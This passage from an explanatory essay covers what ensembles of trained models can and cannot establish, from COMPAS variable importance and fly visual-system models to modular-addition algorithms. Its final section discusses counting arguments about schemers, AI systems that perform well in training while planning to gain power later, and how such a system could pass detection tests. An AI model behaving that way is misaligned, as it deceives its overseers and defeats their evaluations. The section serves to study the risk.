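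Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They couldn't inspect the tool, so they examined a broad class of models that predict its scores well. If at least one of those models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, the range for the class includes COMPAS's own reliance on them. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. They needed the range over the whole class because a range from a few fitted models might leave out the value for COMPAS.

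A range computed from one dataset can still change with the data. Fisher and colleagues derive bounds that account for a finite sample, but *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) finds that existing measures of variable importance over Rashomon sets are unstable when the data change slightly.

### Whether contrived solutions count

Solutions found this way can look artificial, since training did not produce them and evolution or learning might never do so. This does not matter for a claim about every network that performs a task, because a strange network that performs the task is still an exception. If the claim is meant to cover only plausible networks, the definition of the acceptable set should include a checkable criterion for plausibility.

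Robustness to noise is a reasonable criterion for a brain, and the recall networks show what adding it does. At each moment t of the delay, let x(t) be the network's activity after a pulse of size 1, and let q(t) describe how much a small disturbance to each neuron at that moment would change the output at recall. In a linear network, the product x(t)·q(t) equals the output at recall, which must be 1. Where the activity is small, the sensitivity must therefore be large. If E_x is the total squared activity and E_q the total squared sensitivity, which determines how much noise reaches the output, it follows that

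E_x · E_q ≥ τ²

The best aligned network has E_x ≈ 2.7τ and E_q = τ. The chain of 100 neurons has E_x ≈ 0.03τ, so its E_q must be at least about 32τ, and a cap of E_q ≤ 10τ would exclude it. Under that cap, the inequality still permits E_x as low as 0.1τ, 1/27 of the activity in the best aligned network. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* penalised both activity and noise sensitivity, and its optimised networks came close to the theoretical limit but were still high-rank. The noise requirement removes the most extreme chains but leaves many solutions unlike the trained one.

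Extra criteria can count against the ordinary solution. The paper also describes networks trained to match a summary of activity recorded in the motor cortex of mice during a memory task. Networks with very small weights predicted the later, held-out part of the recording poorly because their output failed to decay. Networks with very low activity also did poorly because their output decayed too fast. An intermediate setting, with noise added during training, matched the recordings best. It also reproduced a feature of the real circuit, in which patterns that account for little of the activity strongly influence the decision.

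Qian and Pehlevan raise the objection that their own penalised networks are unrealistic, since recordings from animals doing similar integration tasks look more like the ordinary solution. They reply that unrealistic solutions are needed to find out when and why simple solutions match biology. If researchers can produce only the ordinary solution, they can't tell from its match with the brain what the brain gains by using it.

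Adding a criterion after finding a counterexample narrows the claim. For example, it is false that every network that recalls the pulse has rank 1. The claim becomes true for this task if it is restricted to networks that recall the pulse with the smallest possible weights, but it then reveals much less about what recall requires. If the new criterion is that a model must be reachable by training from small weights, the claim is no longer about the task.

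### When a failed search is evidence

A search may find no counterexample because it got stuck, as a random walk can when the solutions form separate branches. Suppose the network's output, uv, must equal 1 and the weight bound is 2. If a search for the smallest acceptable u starts at (1, 1) and changes the weights gradually, it stops at u ≈ 0.52, where it reaches the bound. The true minimum is about −1.93, on the branch where both weights are negative.

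The failure becomes evidence if one can prove that no acceptable model does better than the best one found. For the two-input neuron of Biswas and colleagues, the pattern (−½, ½) has length 1/√2, so the response to it is at most ‖w‖/√2, and a response of 1 requires ‖w‖ to be at least √2. The solution (−1, 1) has exactly this length, so no search can find a shorter one.

Larger problems of this type also have certificates. The exact solutions for one threshold neuron form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two solutions is also a solution. The squared length of the weights is convex too, so any local minimum is the global one. Standard quadratic programming software finds this minimum. Biswas and colleagues also developed a geometric method and tested it on neurons with up to 300 inputs. Its solutions pointed within about a hundredth of a degree of those from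 the standard software.

This guarantee applies to exact solutions. With a positive tolerance, a neuron may stop responding to a weak pattern, and the set of acceptable solutions can no longer be assumed to be convex. Biswas and colleagues leave a full treatment of noise for non-orthogonal patterns to later work. Fisher and colleagues describe computing model class reliance for neural networks with hidden layers as an open problem, because even minimising the ordinary error of these networks is an open problem.

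When the exact optimum is out of reach, it can still help to compute two ranges, one that may be too narrow and one that may be too wide. Any collection of acceptable models gives the narrow range, because a sampled Rashomon set is always a subset of the full one, as Li, Barnard and Deng (2024) note in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*. Fisher and colleagues' method for linear and kernel models gives the wide range. It computes a boundary that encloses every model in the class, so it cannot leave out an acceptable model. If the wide range contains no exception to a claim, the claim holds for that dataset and model class. If the narrow range contains one, the claim is false. If only the wide range contains one, the question stays open.

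The similarity penalty provides no such outer boundary. Qian and Pehlevan suggest trying it on networks that must learn many tasks at once, where alternatives may be harder to find. If the penalty then failed to produce a different solution, the additional tasks might have ruled out the alternatives, or training might have missed them again.

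## What agreement among sampled models can establish

If a thousand trained models all share a property, exceptions must be rare among the models that training produces. Simple statistics can limit how common those exceptions are, but they can't rule out exceptions among acceptable models that training rarely or never produces.

### No exception in n runs

Suppose a fraction p of all runs of a training procedure would lack the property. Then n independent runs contain no exception with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at

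p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. With 95% confidence, then, the exception rate is below about 3/n.

This limit is loose for small ensembles. Hazelden and colleagues' first 20 networks all separated the pro tasks from the anti tasks, but up to 14% of such runs could still do something else. The limit is 7% for Qian and Pehlevan's 40 ordinary networks. Biswas and Fitzgerald trained 4,500 recurrent networks and none violated the full theory, which gives a limit of 0.07%.

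The formula assumes the runs are independent. If a researcher draws 1,000 models from ten random walks that never leave their starting regions, the effective n is closer to ten. The formula also assumes the researcher chose the property before looking at the models. If the researcher checks k properties from a fixed list and wants 95% confidence that all the limits hold together, each limit is ln(20k)/n instead of 3/n. For 100 properties and 1,000 runs, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.76%.

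Even a perfect test describes only the procedure that produced the runs. For the threshold neuron from earlier sections, the chance that a million successful runs at σ = 0.1 would include a negative w₁ is less than one in a million. The resulting upper limit on the exception rate, 0.0003%, would be correct, since the true rate is about 8 in 10¹³. But with a weight bound of 2, w₁ is negative on 62% of the solution segment.

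### Counting the kinds not yet seen

An ensemble often contains several kinds of solution, and a researcher may want to know how many more there are. Ecologists have the same problem when they trap butterflies and wonder how many species they have missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple estimate while breaking German codes in the Second World War:

chance that the next run gives a new kind ≈ N₁/n

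where N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. To see why this works, imagine setting aside each run in turn and asking whether its kind appears among the others. It is missing exactly when that run is the only one of its kind, so the share of runs that would have been new is N₁/n. If 100 runs fall into five kinds with 60, 30, 8, 1 and 1 members, the chance that the next run is of a sixth kind is about 2%.

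A related method plots the number of kinds found against the number of runs. If kind k makes up a share p_k of all runs, the expected number of kinds after n runs is

K(n) = Σ_k [1 − (1 − p_k)ⁿ]

The curve rises quickly while runs are finding the common kinds and flattens once most of those have been found. Its slope is the chance that the next run gives a new kind, which Good and Turing's formula estimates.

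A kind of model that training never produces has p_k = 0 and adds nothing to the curve at any n. In the decision tree example from the section on enumeration, building trees one question at a time finds only three of the 27 acceptable trees. If this method breaks ties evenly, 20 runs find all three with probability 99.9%. Once the runs have found all three, the curve is flat and Good and Turing's estimate is usually zero, even though the sample is missing 24 acceptable trees.

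Rare kinds cause a milder version of the same problem. At σ = 0.2, about 0.02% of the threshold neuron's successful runs end with a negative w₁. A researcher with 1,000 runs will usually see none of these and estimate zero, but has a 17% chance of seeing exactly one and estimating 0.1%.

Both methods also depend on how networks are divided into kinds. If any difference in weights makes a new kind, every run finds a new one, so N₁/n is 1 and the curve never flattens. If all networks that solve the task count as one kind, a single run is enough to find it.

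A flat curve is more useful when the researcher then changes the procedure. Qian and Pehlevan's 40 ordinary integration networks were all of one type, so the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that a 41st would be a new type was zero. The first network they trained with a similarity penalty was a new type, which showed that the plateau reflected the variety within ordinary training.

### Claims of three strengths

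A statement such as "the first input excites the neuron" can be about all the models a procedure produces, about most models under a stated reference distribution, or about every acceptable model. The table gives three statements about exact solutions for the threshold neuron with a weight bound of 2. A million successful runs at σ = 0.1 would almost certainly produce only models that satisfy all three.

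| Statement | Runs from σ = 0.1 | Equal weight per unit length | Every solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ is positive | True in all but about 8 runs in 10¹³ | True for 38% | False |
| w₁ is not zero | True with probability 1 | True with probability 1 | False: (0, 1) is a solution |
| w₂ is at least ½ | True | True | True |

As the middle row shows, even a perfect uniform sampler can't establish a claim about all acceptable models, because, like the random screening described earlier, it never draws a weight of exactly zero.

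Agreement in a trained ensemble sometimes carries over to a reference distribution. Suppose no region is more than M times as common under the reference distribution as among trained models. If exceptions make up at most 3/n of training runs, they make up at most 3M/n of the reference distribution.

For the threshold neuron at σ = 1, M is about 7.5 relative to equal weight per unit length, once models beyond the weight bound are discarded. If 1,000 of the remaining models agreed on a property, exceptions could occupy at most about 2.2% of the segment. At σ = 0.1, M is about 10⁷⁵, and the same agreement gives no usable limit. M is unknown for most networks, because computing it requires knowing how likely training is to reach each acceptable model.

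No value of n is enough for the universal claim, which still needs a proof or a complete list of models.

### Fifty models of a fly's visual system

Neuroscientists can also judge an ensemble against recordings from the brain it is meant to describe. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) simulated the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion. They started from its connectome, a wiring diagram reconstructed from electron microscope images. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

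Such a diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the strength of each synapse, how quickly a neuron responds or its resting voltage. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that neurons of the same type share these properties, which left 734 unknown numbers. They took the sign of each connection, excitatory or inhibitory, mainly from data on gene expression. They then trained the unknowns by gradient descent until the network, together with a small decoder, could estimate motion in clips from an animated film. They used no recordings of neural activity for training.

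The ten models with the lowest task error, out of 50 trained, were compared with the results of 26 experimental studies. Experimenters already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction of the ensemble was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30.

For other properties the models disagreed. T4c cells in a real fly respond to bright edges moving upwards. Across the 50 models, Lappalainen and colleagues found three clusters:

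| T4c cells in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| Have no preferred direction | 5.357 |

The three clusters' averages differ by about 1% at most, so any tolerance loose enough to accept typical models from all three does not determine T4c's preferred direction. The models that preferred upward and downward motion used different mechanisms. In the downward group, two cell types that feed into T4c, called Mi4 and Mi9, had exchanged their preferences for light and dark. Keeping only the models with the measured T4c direction ruled out this mechanism and gave the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9, without requiring recordings from either cell type.

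A recording from the fly can test coverage in a way that more training runs cannot, because the fly's circuit did not come from the modellers' training procedure. If no model had matched the measured T4c response, either the ensemble would have lacked the relevant solutions or the simplified neurons would have been unable to produce them. A match shows that the ensemble includes solutions that resemble the fly in this respect, though other kinds of solution may still be missing.

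Even with a sample of 50 models, up to 6% of runs could produce kinds of model that the sample doesn't include. According to the methods section, all 50 started from the same parameter values. If so, their differences came from randomness during training, such as which film clips were chosen and how they were altered. In Apicella and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, varying the order of the data usually produced less disagreement than varying the initial weights.

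Lappalainen and colleagues suggest using consistency across the ensemble as a measure of confidence for untested cell types. The 32 correct predictions support this. If the tested types were a random sample of all types, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 9%, by the earlier calculation with cell types in place of runs. But experimenters did not pick the types at random, and neighbouring cells in one circuit are hardly independent.

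Stronger support comes from networks whose 734 parameters were left at random values while only the decoder was trained. These networks still predicted the preferences for light and dark accurately, but they predicted the preferences for motion direction poorly. That the light and dark preferences appear under two very different ways of choosing parameters suggests that the wiring and the signs of the connections largely determine them. The direction preferences depend on where training ends, so the coverage of the ensemble matters much more for them.

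### How many recordings remove the ambiguity

It is easier to study whether a wiring diagram determines activity in general when the right answer is known. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used a simulated network, the teacher, in place of the brain. They gave a student network the teacher's connections but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how steeply each one responds to input. They then trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons and checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers used real wiring, from the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and the one that tracks heading in adult flies.

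In the talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran explained that knowing the wiring and the task was often not enough to predict a network's activity, because student networks with the teacher's connections can perform the same task with different activity. Recordings from a small subset of neurons removed this ambiguity. The number of neurons needed depended on how many dimensions the network's activity occupied, not on the network's size. Students without the wiring diagram failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

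Suppose, for example, that the total input to neuron i is m_i κ(t), where κ(t) is a signal shared by the whole network and the multiples m_i are known from the connectome. Measuring the input to one neuron then reveals κ(t), and hence the input to every other neuron, whether the network has 100 neurons or 10,000. Two shared signals require measurements from two suitably chosen neurons. If the multiples are unknown, measuring one neuron gives no information about how strongly the signal drives the others.

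Lappalainen and colleagues found that sparse wiring also narrows the range of possible models. They built artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, then trained copies with the same connections but unknown connection strengths. The median correlation between the activity of a neuron and its copy was 0.85 when only 10% of possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When noisy measurements of the strengths were also available, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

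In all these experiments, the added constraints shrink the set of acceptable models, which makes it easier to cover. In a simulation, researchers can also compare the students directly with the teacher, so they can detect when students agree with one another but are all wrong about the teacher, which they can't do with an ensemble alone.

### One algorithm or several for modular addition

Modular addition is a standard test of whether trained networks find the same solution. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock face p is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. Nanda and colleagues analysed small transformers, the type of network used in language models, and found that these networks place the numbers on a circle and add their angles. With p = 12, the number 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same angle as 30°, the position of 1.

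In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and showed that similar networks can use another, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The averages for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The line for the answer 1 is at 15°. The average for 10 and 3 lies on this line about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, and the average for 0 and 1 lies on it almost at the edge.

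The methods give different scores to a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c))

where ω sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor makes a Pizza network less confident when a and b lie far apart. If they lie on opposite sides, as 1 and 7 do on a clock, their average is the centre and the network cannot tell which line it is on. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network with p = 59, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

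In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the method a transformer learned depended on its architecture. They introduced a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much the transformer's attention, which weighs the inputs against each other, can vary. Networks tended to learn the Pizza at low values and the Clock at high values. The transition was fairly sharp and occurred at higher values in wider networks. An ensemble trained at a single setting might therefore have contained only one of the two methods.

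Both methods also came from a selected part of the sample, the networks that passed Zhong and colleagues' strict numerical test for circular structure in the learned representations of the numbers. Only 34% of one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy passed, and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers did. Some of the networks that failed arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later study.

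*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including Zhong and colleagues'. Its own experiments use a two-layer network of threshold neurons. The two accounts are compatible if circles are the usual result in that architecture and under the settings most researchers choose, but given the 34% figure, the regularity does not hold for every accurate network.

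McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to carry out the same general method. They trained networks with one to four layers across many settings and values of p. Nearly all first-layer neurons responded to each input as a wave of a single frequency, which is the number of times the wave repeats as the input runs from 0 to p. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network combines several frequencies to single one out.

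Their formula for the output shows why networks use several frequencies. The score for a candidate that is off by d is

Σ_f cos(2πfd/p)

The correct answer has d = 0 and scores 1 per frequency. With p = 59 and one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.994, only 0.006 less than the correct one. With the three frequencies 3, 17 and 44, which Zhong and colleagues found in one of their networks, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 1.94.

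McCracken and colleagues point out that a network can get every answer right with a single frequency, but that training seldom finds such solutions, and that they appear only at the edge of the range of settings searched. There is therefore good evidence that trained networks normally combine several frequencies, but not every accurate network does.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal geometry of 703 networks per architecture. If a first-layer neuron's waves for the two inputs have the same phase, the activity of the neurons with that frequency forms a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, it forms a torus, the surface of a ring. Transformers with fixed attention and with full attention both gave mainly discs, with nearly identical distributions of phases. A network that Zhong and colleagues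 had published as an example of the Clock also gave mainly discs. An architecture that receives the two numbers side by side gave a torus, which can be flattened into the disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Even if none of the 703 transformers with full attention used it, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.4% on its rate in such runs, and the rate could be higher under other training settings. Their claim of universality is about what training finds, so it is consistent with the existence of other solutions such as the Clock.

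The disagreement is also partly about what counts as the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues distinguished networks by how their outputs depend on the inputs, whereas McCracken and colleagues grouped them by a more abstract plan. By Good and Turing's method, the same ensemble could contain several kinds under one definition and only one under the other. It is less clear whether the common plan describes the networks that failed the test for circles.

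### Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems

A dispute in AI safety centres on the opposite inference, from the set of acceptable models to what training will produce. The dispute is about schemers, which are AI systems that behave well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith examined the argument that schemers could have a very wide range of long-term goals, since almost any such goal gives them a reason to perform well during training. Systems that aren't scheming have a narrower range of possible goals, because those goals must themselves lead to good performance. On this argument, most well-performing models would be schemers, so training would probably produce one.

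Carlsmith distinguished this strict version from a looser one, which he gave more weight. In the looser version, he argued only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and that the possibility therefore deserves serious attention unless there is reason to think training avoids it.

A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The missing step is how training chooses among them. In full,

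odds of X = (number of Xs / number of Ys) × (average chance of each X / average chance of each Y)

A counting argument supplies the first ratio. The conclusion follows only if the second is not small enough to cancel it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will fail on new data. Far more functions fit the training examples and fail elsewhere than fit them and generalise, yet trained networks usually generalise. Belrose and Pope also reject the underlying assumption that possibilities should be assigned equal probability when nothing is known to favour one over another, because the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

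Equal weighting of functions can fail badly, as Mingard and colleagues' experiment on odd and even digits shows. If all labellings of the 100 new images were equally likely, a network would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁷ of making at most two errors. Their trained networks averaged about two errors. The objection about dividing up possibilities also applies to weights, as the example of rewriting w₁ as u² showed.

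Defenders of counting arguments can reply that one should count weight settings instead of functions. Random networks that fit the training data often predict new data well, so counting by volume in weight space does not imply that networks generally overfit. This avoids the objection about overfitting, but the argument then requires that schemers fill more of weight space than other well-performing models, and that training samples solutions roughly in proportion to volume. Nobody has measured the volume of schemers. The guess-and-check experiments showed that whether training follows volume depends on the initial scale, the amount of data and the quantity compared.

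Another reply is that networks generalise because researchers spent decades finding architectures and training methods that make them do so. It was reasonable to expect overfitting before that work, and on this view it is reasonable to expect scheming until someone finds methods that prevent it. The reply assumes that today's methods don't already favour non-schemers for other reasons. The analogy is also imperfect, because guess-and-check found networks that predicted well without any refined training method, though researchers had chosen the architecture.

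In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments to a creationist one. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, note that very few of them work, and conclude that evolution could not have found a working one. But evolution does not draw whole sequences at random, so the count alone doesn't give the odds. The comparison applies to the strict version, which assumes a uniform draw. The looser version doesn't, but it still can't derive a probability from the number of ways without some estimate of how training selects among models.

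The second ratio can be extreme even in very small systems. In the threshold neuron with a weight bound of 2, solutions with a negative w₁ outnumber those with a positive w₁ by 1.6 to 1 when each unit of length counts equally. Training from σ = 1 divides these odds by about 6, and training from σ = 0.1 divides them by about two trillion. Belrose and Pope's objection shows that such a bias can invalidate a conclusion based on counting solutions. Concluding that schemers are unlikely would also require showing that the bias is against them, since a bias of the same size could favour them.

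If even one possible schemer performs well enough in training to fall within the tolerance, then good performance does not prove that a model isn't scheming. One counterexample is enough, so this conclusion doesn't depend on how many such schemers there are or on any premise about sampling.

A developer also could not settle the matter by training many models and finding no schemer. The 3/n limit assumes that the researcher recognises every exception. If a test detects a schemer with probability d and all n models pass, the upper limit on the rate of schemers is about 3/(nd). With 1,000 models and a test that catches half of schemers, the limit is 0.6%. A schemer tries to look like any other model when tested, so d could be close to zero. If d is 0.003 or below, 1,000 passes give no limit.
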